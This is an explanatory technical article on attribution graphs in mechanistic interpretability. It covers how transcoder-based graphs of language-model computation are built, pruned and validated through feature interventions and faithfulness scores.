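# Testing whether attribution graphs describe the real mechanisms of language models

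## What does an attribution graph claim about a model, and why must the claim be tested?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model seems to have produced a particular output. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by the computations inside them. Nobody designs those computations directly; they form during training, and researchers have to work them out afterwards. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time.

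A language model should complete the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". It could do this in at least two ways. It might go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between the two cities that doesn't involve Texas. Both routes give the same answer. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph for this prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The graph contains both a path through Texas and shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. The way researchers make the graph leaves open whether Gemma itself works like this.

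### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream. Every layer takes this total as input and adds its result to it.

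Attention layers and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers add to the residual stream. Attention moves information between token positions. It computes a set of weights, the attention pattern, that determine how much each position takes from the positions before it, and then carries over a linear transformation of the information there. An MLP layer works within one position and passes the vector through a large bank of simple nonlinear units called neurons. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors along the way. At the end, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, called an output logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

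### Features and transcoders

Neurons are poor units for analysing a model because most respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the neurons' activity in terms of units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

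Attribution graphs use a transcoder as the auxiliary network, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the standard form. The transcoder computes feature activations $z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$ from the MLP's input $h$, where $f$ is a function that leaves most entries at zero, and then predicts the output as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is the direction it responds to, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the output. Training penalises the gap between predicted and true output and the amount of feature activity, while the language model stays fixed. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features in each layer.

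In a per-layer transcoder (PLT) a feature writes only to the output of its own layer. Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits with transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), growing paths through the model one step at a time and keeping those with the highest attributions. Ameisen and colleagues moved to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, so that the predicted output of layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features of every layer up to $\ell$:

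$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. On average, 88 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. Their CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

The extra reach makes graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" the PLT graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In place of that path, the CLT graph had only features in layer 1. The CLT graph is much easier to read, but it departs from the layer-by-layer structure of the model that it is supposed to explain.

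### Building a graph for one prompt

Researchers can replace the model's MLP layers with a trained transcoder's reconstructions of their outputs. This replacement model runs on any text, but small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow. To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model, which is closer to the original. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, which they then treat as constants. They also record the transcoder's reconstruction error at each layer and position, and add it back as another constant.

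Freezing attention and normalisation removes every nonlinearity except the features' own activation functions. The input to any feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and this is what lets researchers draw a graph at all. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

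$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. To take invented numbers: if a Texas feature has activation 4 and its linear weight onto a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2, and the Texas feature supplies 2 units of whatever total input the "say Austin" feature receives. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that ends in an error node has no explanation further back.

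The frozen patterns have a cost, since the graph records what attention carried from Dallas to the end of the sentence but leaves out why attention went to Dallas. (OpenMOSS, another research group, has since extended the method with interpretable attention, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now supports such graphs.)

One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one target. Hanna and Ameisen limited the computation to the 7,500 most influential features, and each graph took between a few seconds and a minute or two. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, too many to read, so researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edge weights, scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and call the resulting matrix $A$. The sum $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$, which equals $(I - A)^{-1} - I$, then gives the influence of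 every node on every other along paths of any length. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the nodes roughly tenfold and the edges roughly five-hundredfold. They call the thresholds arbitrary, and changing them can greatly change the graph's size. One graph for an acronym prompt had 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at the default 80% and 27 at 70%. Because the calculation drops the signs, a feature that strongly suppresses the answer ranks as high as one that promotes it equally strongly.

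The remaining graph is still dense, so researchers use their judgement to simplify it. They label each feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active, then group features that seem to play the same role on this prompt into a supernode. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They grouped the three together because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. They also tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but found no method that covered the cases they needed. The "Texas" box in a published diagram is therefore a human interpretation of several features. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku.

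### What the nodes and edges assert

Read as a description of Gemma, the Dallas graph implies several causal claims. The Texas node implies that Gemma represents something to do with Texas while processing this sentence, and that this representation affects the answer. The edge from Dallas to Texas implies that the word "Dallas" causes the representation, and the edge from Texas to "say Austin" implies that the representation raises the score of "Austin". The shortcut implies that some of the support for "Austin" does not pass through Texas.

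These claims have checkable consequences. If someone weakens the Texas features inside Gemma, the logit for "Austin" should fall, while the Dallas features, which come earlier in the chain, should not change. Some support for "Austin" should remain through the shortcut. Since edges have sizes as well as directions, the graph also implies how large the changes should be.

An attribution graph's claims cover only one prompt. The Landscape report (Lindsey et al.) calls these graphs "execution traces". A graph can show the steps from Dallas to Austin for this prompt, but it does not directly show how Gemma stores facts about capitals in general.

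The edge weights are correct by arithmetic within the local replacement model, but applying them to Gemma requires an assumption about the MLP neurons that the researchers replaced. Where the local replacement model has a Texas feature feeding a "say Austin" feature, Gemma has layers of these neurons. On the original prompt, the transcoder and the errors together give the same output as the neurons. The graph's causal claims are about what the neurons would do if the Texas signal were weaker, and nobody has observed that by the time the graph is drawn.

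### Why agreement of outputs proves little

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model whatever the quality of the transcoder, so this match is not evidence that the graph is right. If a transcoder had learned nothing and always predicted zero, the error at each layer would equal the whole output of the MLP. Adding that error back would restore the original computation, and the logits would match exactly, but the graph would explain nothing. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which fits a function near one point and can depart from it further away.

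In a more demanding comparison, Ameisen and colleagues left the errors out. They ran the plain replacement model, with attention working normally, and counted how often its most likely next token matched the underlying model's. With the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the two matched about 50% of the time. The test prompts were short random passages from the Pile, an open collection of training text, excluding its books. The researchers kept only cases in which the underlying model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" tokens. This makes the test harder than ordinary text would, because it removes the easy continuations, but it also means that the figure does not cover the model's mistakes.

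On the 50% of prompts that failed, the transcoder's features were not enough to reproduce the model's choice without the error terms. This does not make every graph for those prompts wrong, since one bad reconstruction at any step can change the final token while leaving most of the computation intact. On the half that succeeded, the match is weak evidence about mechanism because different mechanisms can produce the same token. On the Dallas prompt, for example, a two-step inference and a memorised association both produce "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function, one that differs from the model's on unfamiliar inputs.

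There is some direct evidence that a replacement model can match the original model's outputs more closely without explaining them better. For the Landscape report, researchers fine-tuned a set of transcoders for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, so that the replacement model's predictions would follow the original's more closely. The divergence dropped from 0.33 to 0.20, yet the graphs became, if anything, slightly less complete. Their replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes, fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

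### Interpretability, sufficiency and faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three properties that a good graph should have, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Interpretability is how well people understand what the features, the supernodes and the whole graph mean. The researchers measure parts of this, for instance by using language models to score features, but they rely heavily on subjective judgement and leave readers to decide whether the supernodes make sense. Labels can be wrong even for simple tasks. In their study of addition, the researchers at first thought a feature detected "a sum ending in 5", because they had judged it by the texts in which it was active. It actually detects "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

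A graph is sufficient if it contains enough to account for the output. The 50% match is a strict measure of sufficiency, and the replacement score and the related completeness score are more lenient ones. None of these measures applies to the simplified diagrams that appear in papers. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure their sufficiency, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

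Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the underlying model. A graph could be clear and leave nothing to error nodes, yet still be unfaithful. Passive observation cannot establish faithfulness, so researchers change features inside the underlying model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish testing faithfulness from testing whether a component is necessary. If Gemma reaches "Austin" by two routes at once, it may still output "Austin" when researchers disable the route through Texas, even though it normally uses that route.

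Papers use the word "faithful" in different ways. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often call a circuit faithful when it is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. They add that circuits built from CLTs need more evidence, because researchers must check the transcoder as well as the circuit. They also complain that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

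### Graphs as a source of hypotheses

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who built the method, state that their graphs provide hypotheses about Haiku, not definite conclusions. The Landscape report takes the same view and extends it to the work of several laboratories. The report grew out of a software release in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs on open models, along with a web interface on Neuronpedia. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) later described the library, and it lists interventions to verify one's reading of a circuit as one of the four basic steps of the work. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote its own library, and the company Goodfire built an internal version.

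The Landscape report collects the results of these efforts. Eighteen researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, published it in August 2025. According to Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, the groups divided the work to avoid duplication, and four teams between them trained and compared eleven types of transcoder. They reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models, and found the same gaps and uninterpretable parts.

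The report classes attribution graphs as an "unsupervised" method, one that helps researchers notice mechanisms they would not have guessed. Researchers then need targeted experiments to test those mechanisms. In 2025 this testing was still largely manual. The report's open questions include whether grouping features, picking out the key pathways and validating them with perturbations can become more systematic, or even automatic, and whether AI agents could carry out the whole process, proposing a mechanism from a graph and then designing the interventions and unusual inputs to test it.

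## How are hypotheses tested by changing features, and what does a result show?

Researchers test a graph by intervening on the underlying model, which contains no transcoder features. To change a feature, they have to alter the model's MLP outputs using the vectors that the feature would write to them. This is easy with a per-layer transcoder (PLT), where each feature writes to one layer, but the features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) supernode write to many layers, so researchers must also decide which layers to alter.

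### Constrained and iterative patching

Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure that they call constrained patching:

1. Choose the features, a range of layers and a factor $M$ by which to multiply the features' activations.
2. Run the model normally on the prompt and record its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, compute an altered MLP output.
4. Clamp the MLP outputs in the range to these values, keep the recorded attention patterns, and let the later layers run.

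If $y^{\ell}$ is the original MLP output, $a_i$ the activation of a chosen feature and $d_i^{\ell}$ the vector it writes to layer $\ell$, the altered output is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\sum_i a_i\, d_i^{\ell}$$

Multiplying the features' values by 0 ablates them. Multiplying by −1 reverses the sign of each value, which subtracts twice the feature's original contribution.

Adding or subtracting a feature's vector at every layer while the model runs is simpler than clamping, but it can count the effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes one unit each to the outputs of layers 2 and 3, and the neurons in layer 3 produce their unit only because of what they receive from layer 2. If a researcher subtracts the unit at layer 2, layer 3 stops producing its own. Subtracting the feature's vector at layer 3 as well leaves the total one unit too low. Over many layers, the excess can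 become large. Clamping prevents this because the neurons inside the range can't react to the change.

Clamping also hides part of a feature's effect. If the clamped range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 responds to the change, but the clamped outputs of layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least part of the effect that response would have had on later layers. Clamping every layer would leave no reaction to observe, so the range has to end earlier, and no single endpoint captures a feature's whole effect.

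Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range layer by layer, so they respond to the change. This includes knock-on effects, but only as the transcoder computes them, and the transcoder is itself being tested. Errors also build up through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges because it limits indirect effects. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default, but also offers constrained patching and a third method that allows only direct effects.

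### Direct effects and knock-on effects

Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C, where A is the Dallas supernode, B is Texas and C is "say Austin". A researcher suppresses A, and B weakens. This does little to confirm the chain, because with attention frozen B was almost bound to weaken. The experiment subtracts the decoder vectors used to compute the weight of the edge from A to B, sends the difference along the same frozen routes and measures it with the same encoder vector. If the clamped range ends at the layer where B reads its input, B is certain to weaken, and Ameisen and colleagues write that the researcher gets this effect "for free".

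The real test is what happens to C and to the output, which depends on how the model's own neurons respond and can't be determined from the edge weights. Lindsey and colleagues note that these later effects can differ from the graph because mechanisms it missed may overwhelm a direct effect, or because a multi-step effect it shows may not exist in the model. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, since these are easy to interpret and don't depend on how the transcoder represents the model.

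### An acronym, a sport and a sum

The 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its graph has a path from each word to features for saying that word's initial, and from there to features for "say DA_" and "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each supernode's value by −1, one supernode at a time. Suppressing a word also suppressed the features for its initial, but much of that effect is guaranteed. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", which is more informative because "say DA_" is further along the chain. Suppressing "say _A" by the same factor barely changed the logit for "DAG". That supernode contained one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and an effect appeared only when the researchers increased the strength to −5.

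The same model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The graph shows two parallel paths, one from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and one from Michael Jordan to basketball. If the paths are parallel, suppressing the start of one should lower the answer's logit with little effect on the other path. Suppressing the supernode at the start of either path did have a large effect on the logit and a smaller one on the other supernode.

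For the sum 36+59, the researchers turned to Haiku. The graph contains one pathway for the last digit and another for the rough size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 or in 9 suppressed the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact, while suppressing the features for rough size did the reverse. The outputs fit this picture less neatly. With the "_6" features suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt". The results support the separation of the two pathways better than they support any account of what the last-digit pathway computes when half its input is missing. (Whether these features show how models represent numbers at all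 is a separate dispute.)

Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 active in an unexpected place. It is active when Haiku predicts the year 1995 in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the prediction, but the indirect effect, through later features for the sum, was strong enough to change the year. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than most, because the change came mainly through the later features and the researchers could work out the new answer in advance.

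### Swapping states

Lindsey and colleagues also ran the Dallas test on Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. The researchers then took the features that represent California from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

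Swapping features is a stronger test than suppressing them, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin" but few would make it output "Sacramento". The result implies that later parts of Haiku use these features to identify the state and retrieve its capital. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut from Dallas. Swaps to places that aren't US states needed larger injections, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

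### Planning a rhyme

Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether these features act as a plan. They suppressed both and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one token position at a time. Only the injection at the line break affected the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature also changed the middle of the line to words that suited "habit".

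They repeated the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, using "rabbit" and "green" as the planned words, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This shows that Haiku can act on such a feature when it is injected, but not how often Haiku plans without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the CLT lacks the right features.

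Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning in the Qwen-3 models, with two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that suits the word. Their simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it.

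The researchers used a fixed rule to identify planning features. A feature qualified if it promoted the planned word, or if that word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set these features to zero on prompts the model got right, and raised them to five times their usual activation on prompts it got wrong. Zeroing hurt performance and boosting greatly improved it, but both effects occurred almost entirely on prompts that needed "an", where the model has to choose the less common article. Boosting random features did not help, although zeroing them sometimes hurt performance.

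They then tested whether the "accountant" feature simply raises the logit for "an" directly, with no intermediate step. They repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which blocks every indirect route. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the feature now did harm as often as it helped. Much of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those for "say a/an". Few other published case studies test the intermediate steps so directly.

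Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and injected those of another rhyme at seven times their original strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for their ordinary rhyming, so the first condition was met fairly well. The middle of the line also changed, but the altered words did not help the model reach the new rhyme. When the researchers steered a model towards that rhyme and gave it either the altered or the original line, minus the last word, it found the rhyme about equally often. A change in the intermediate text is therefore weak evidence of backward planning unless someone checks that the new text suits the new ending.

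### Practice outside Anthropic

Hanna and colleagues reproduced the state swap in Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4, set the California features to 10 times their original value, and constrained the intervention to layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin", originally the top answer, fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.30. In a second case, they held the features for Spanish at −2 times their value while Gemma continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and it switched to English.

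Neuronpedia added steering to its web interface in August 2025, so anyone can try such tests without writing code. In Lin's demonstration, suppressing "Texas" on the Dallas prompt made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing "capital" made it answer "Texas". Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit but not proof.

The published evidence for Goodfire's work is thinner. Its researchers made a graph of GPT-2's response to "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" to find out how the model continues with a number above 11. According to the Landscape report by Lindsey and colleagues, some features were active only for years ending near 11 and promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the input, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The report gives no results from interventions, so these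 descriptions are interpretations of the graph. The odd-even feature would be a good one to test, since it may be a quirk of GPT-2 or of the transcoder. The report also describes graphs of rhyming that show separate features for words that "end in -nt" and "end in -en", but it leaves open whether the underlying model itself combines such partial cues.

The Landscape report does not link any particular interventions to Attribute, EleutherAI's library. The largest set of intervention tests with an EleutherAI author used graphs from Neuronpedia instead. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automatically grouped Gemma's features into supernodes by how each feature responded to a handful of related prompts. They then ran 44,596 swaps between entities such as states, books and paintings. Unlike Anthropic, they did not freeze attention,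 so fewer of the effects were guaranteed in advance. However, they added scaled decoder vectors at the downstream layers, which risks double-counting, so their steering factors may not be comparable with Anthropic's.

Their controls are the most useful part. For each swap, they drew an equal number of random features from the same layers but outside the relevant supernodes. They also tried the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of meaning. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, the automatic supernodes redirected Gemma to "Austin" in 40 cases, the human-made supernodes in 38, the most influential features in 6, and the random features in none. The meaning of the features evidently mattered, not just their number or influence.

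### The researcher's choices

In three of the four domains, changing Birardi and Paulo's random features suppressed the original answer more than changing the labelled ones did, although it didn't steer Gemma towards any particular alternative. The loss of an answer is therefore poor evidence that the suppressed features produced it. This weakens the many tests that report only a fall in the correct answer's logit, and is a good reason to prefer tests that swap features and predict the new answer.

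Researchers also make several choices that favour a positive result. They decide which features form a supernode, how strongly to steer, and often which layers to clamp. Ameisen and colleagues typically try a range of end layers and report the one with the largest effect. There is a reason to search. The "Analytics" features in the acronym prompt act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so a clamp that extends past those layers blocks the route it is meant to test. But the best of many attempts will look stronger than a typical one. The authors call this validation "very coarse", since it usually checks only the direction of an effect, for several features at once, when the graph implies a size for every feature at every layer. (Their broader comparison, with a fixed rule for the layers, found a correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and the effects of ablation.)

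Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, which removed one source of flexibility. Birardi and Paulo allowed themselves more. They counted a swap as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, and they searched for a better strength when the default failed. This flexibility is less worrying because their random features almost never worked, even with a similar search over strengths.

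Strong steering needs justification. Setting features to zero is the natural test of whether they matter, but Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples to change the output, and they often injected features at well above normal activations. When researchers replaced "antonym" features with "synonym" features in Haiku, the answer changed only at about four times the normal activation, and they used six. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths ad hoc. They suspect that their experiments capture each mechanism only incompletely, even when the features have the role shown in the graph. A supernode may contain only some of the features that do a job, and a clamped range includes only part of what those features write. If so, a large factor would make up for the missing parts.

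That is plausible, but the same result could arise if the features play a small part and the researcher has changed them by a large amount. Multiplying a feature by a negative factor also removes its signal and adds the opposite one, which can cancel support for the answer that arrives by another route. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the effect across the full range of strengths, with matched random features at each strength.

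### Backup routes and null results

When ablating a feature has no effect, the reason may be a backup route, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with three kinds of logic gate. Suppose two components, $A_1$ and $A_2$, both feed a component $B$ that affects the output. In an AND gate, $B$ needs both. In an OR gate, either is enough. In an ADDER gate, each contributes a share.

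Researchers need two experiments to tell the gates apart. In the first, they run the model on the normal prompt but replace $A_1$ with its value from a corrupted prompt, which has been altered so that the right answer changes. In the second, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore only $A_1$ to its normal value.

| Gate | Remove $A_1$ from the normal run | Restore only $A_1$ in the corrupted run |
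|---|---|---|
| AND | $B$'s effect disappears | Nothing changes |
| OR | Nothing changes | $B$'s effect returns |
| ADDER | $B$'s effect shrinks | Part of $B$'s effect returns |

Removal alone misses OR gates and restoration alone misses AND gates, so Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the connections they find. Connections that appear only under removal belong to AND gates, those that appear only under restoration belong to OR gates, and those that appear under both are additive. The cut-off for a significant effect has to be equally strict in both searches, or some additive connections are misclassified. Removing every possible combination of components would also reveal the OR gates, but the number of combinations grows too quickly for this to be practical. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates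 often joined different functions that were all necessary.

Attribution graphs, like circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, can fail to show whether a feature needs all of its inputs or only one. Suppose two features each supply 3 units of input to a third. If the third becomes active only above 5 units, it needs both inputs, as in an AND gate. If its threshold is 2, either input activates it, and adding the other only makes it more active. The graph shows two edges of weight 3 in both cases.

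The first experiment would run the Dallas prompt, replace the Texas features with their values from the Oakland prompt, and check whether the model still answers "Austin". The second would run the Oakland prompt, insert the Texas features at their normal strength, and check whether the model now answers "Austin". If it does in both, Texas is one of two sufficient routes, and the null result from the ablation would have been misleading. The published swaps are similar, but they remove one state and insert another at the same time, and at several times the normal strength, so they can't distinguish the three structures.

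## How well do graphs predict the effects of interventions overall?

Individual interventions test the claims a researcher chooses, usually about the most interesting part of a graph. Aggregate measures cover the rest. Some are scores, calculated from the graph alone, that measure how much of it leads back to error nodes. Others come from experiments that perturb every feature in a graph, or the replacement model as a whole, and compare the results with the underlying model's behavior.

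### Influence, replacement and completeness

Both standard scores use the influence matrix $B = (I - A)^{-1} - I$, which is also used for pruning. Each entry of $B$ is the sum of the products of input shares along every route from one node to another. When a graph has several candidate outputs, Ameisen and colleagues average the outputs' rows of $B$, weighted by each output's probability.

For example, a small graph might have one output that draws 0.75 of its input from a feature F and 0.25 from an error node. F draws 0.6 of its input from a token and 0.4 from another error node. The token's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. F's error node has an influence of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, and the output's error node has an influence of 0.25. Routes can start only at these three nodes, so their influences sum to 1. The replacement score is the token's share, 0.45.

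The completeness score looks only one step back from each node. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives the definition as the fraction of each node's inputs that come from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output itself gets a weight equal to its probability, here 1, and F gets 0.75:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.75} = \frac{1.20}{1.75} \approx 0.69$$

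Completeness is higher because F counts as a fully explained input to the output, even though 40% of F's own input is unexplained. The replacement score also counts that 40% as an unexplained share of F's contribution to the output. The two scores differ more as routes get longer. In a chain of five steps where 80% of every node's input is explained, completeness is 0.8 and replacement is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

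A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can get a higher replacement score than a per-layer transcoder (PLT) without explaining any single step better. On one prompt, whose next word is "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the PLT graph. Completeness, which measures how much each graph explains step by step, was almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Most of the gap in replacement scores probably comes from the CLT's shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps against 3.7 for the PLT on another prompt. The replacement score doesn't measure whether the underlying model also takes these shorter paths.

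Pruning lowers both scores, because researchers count the removed nodes as errors. When Ameisen and colleagues cut the acronym graph from 236 nodes to 55, its completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Neuronpedia scores simplified graphs more strictly, counting only features that someone has grouped as explained, according to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025).

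Neither score measures whether the explanation is true, because a feature counts as an explained input even if the underlying model computes nothing like it. The scores also depend on the prompt. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, which uses features averaged over whole turns of a conversation, both scores rose with conversation length across 300 examples. The reason is unknown, but longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or the tokens themselves may account for less of the influence.

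### Perturbing everything

Ameisen and colleagues ran three broader experiments on the underlying model. In one, they ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how far the model's output distribution shifted. A feature's influence best predicted the size of this shift, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output, and then its activation. The routes through other features, which influence includes, therefore help predict which features matter.

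The next experiment tested influence between features. Again on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature and recorded the relative change in the activation of each downstream feature. The Spearman correlation between this change and the influence in the graph averaged 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranks all the effects in the right order of size. In the three examples they plot, few pairs of features have a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

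Two design choices make the correlation of 0.72 less impressive than it looks. The researchers took absolute values, since influence has no sign, so a feature that excites another in the graph but suppresses it in the model would count as a success. They also clamped only a short range, from the ablated feature's own layer to two layers later, which they call arbitrary. Direct effects inside that range follow almost automatically from the frozen weights. The correlation therefore combines these nearly certain effects with less certain knock-on effects, and there is no separate figure for the knock-on effects.

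The third experiment compared the local replacement model with the underlying model. The researchers froze attention in both, made the same change to both at one token position, and subtracted the unperturbed activations to measure each model's response. They tried changing the activations in a random direction, changing them along a feature's encoder vector, and changing a feature further upstream. They consider the upstream changes the most realistic.

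One layer after the change, the responses of the underlying model and the replacement model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of exactly 0.4, so the replacement model seems to get the size of the response roughly right and its direction somewhat wrong. The discrepancies compound over later layers, where the direction gets worse gradually but the errors in size can become catastrophic. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause, because the underlying model rescales its activations after a change, whereas the local replacement model keeps the old scale.

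PLTs showed broadly similar agreement in direction. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the case studies, in which interventions usually had the expected effects. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this tension, and their discussion of limitations partly explains it. The case studies check only the direction of an effect, which is an easier test to pass. The replacement model predicts effects reasonably well for a few layers but much worse after many, so a graph may be right about the broad outline of a mechanism and wrong about its details. Constrained patching probably helps as well, since it writes a feature's contributions directly into several layers and leaves fewer later layers in which errors can build up.

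### When the measures disagree

Improving one measure often doesn't improve the others, which suggests that they don't all track the same quality. In the 18-layer model, larger CLTs had better replacement and completeness scores, with diminishing returns, but responded to perturbations slightly less like the underlying model. Choosing a transcoder by these scores could therefore mean choosing a less faithful one.

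The Landscape report contains two more cases. In the first, the fine-tuning brought the replacement model's outputs closer to GPT-2's but lowered the replacement score, although the unexplained share of the MLP outputs barely changed (0.226 before, 0.23 after). In the second, adding a linear "skip" connection from each transcoder's input to its output reduced reconstruction error in GPT-2 without raising replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything that passes through it counts fully toward reconstruction, but only the part that came from earlier features counts toward the replacement score.

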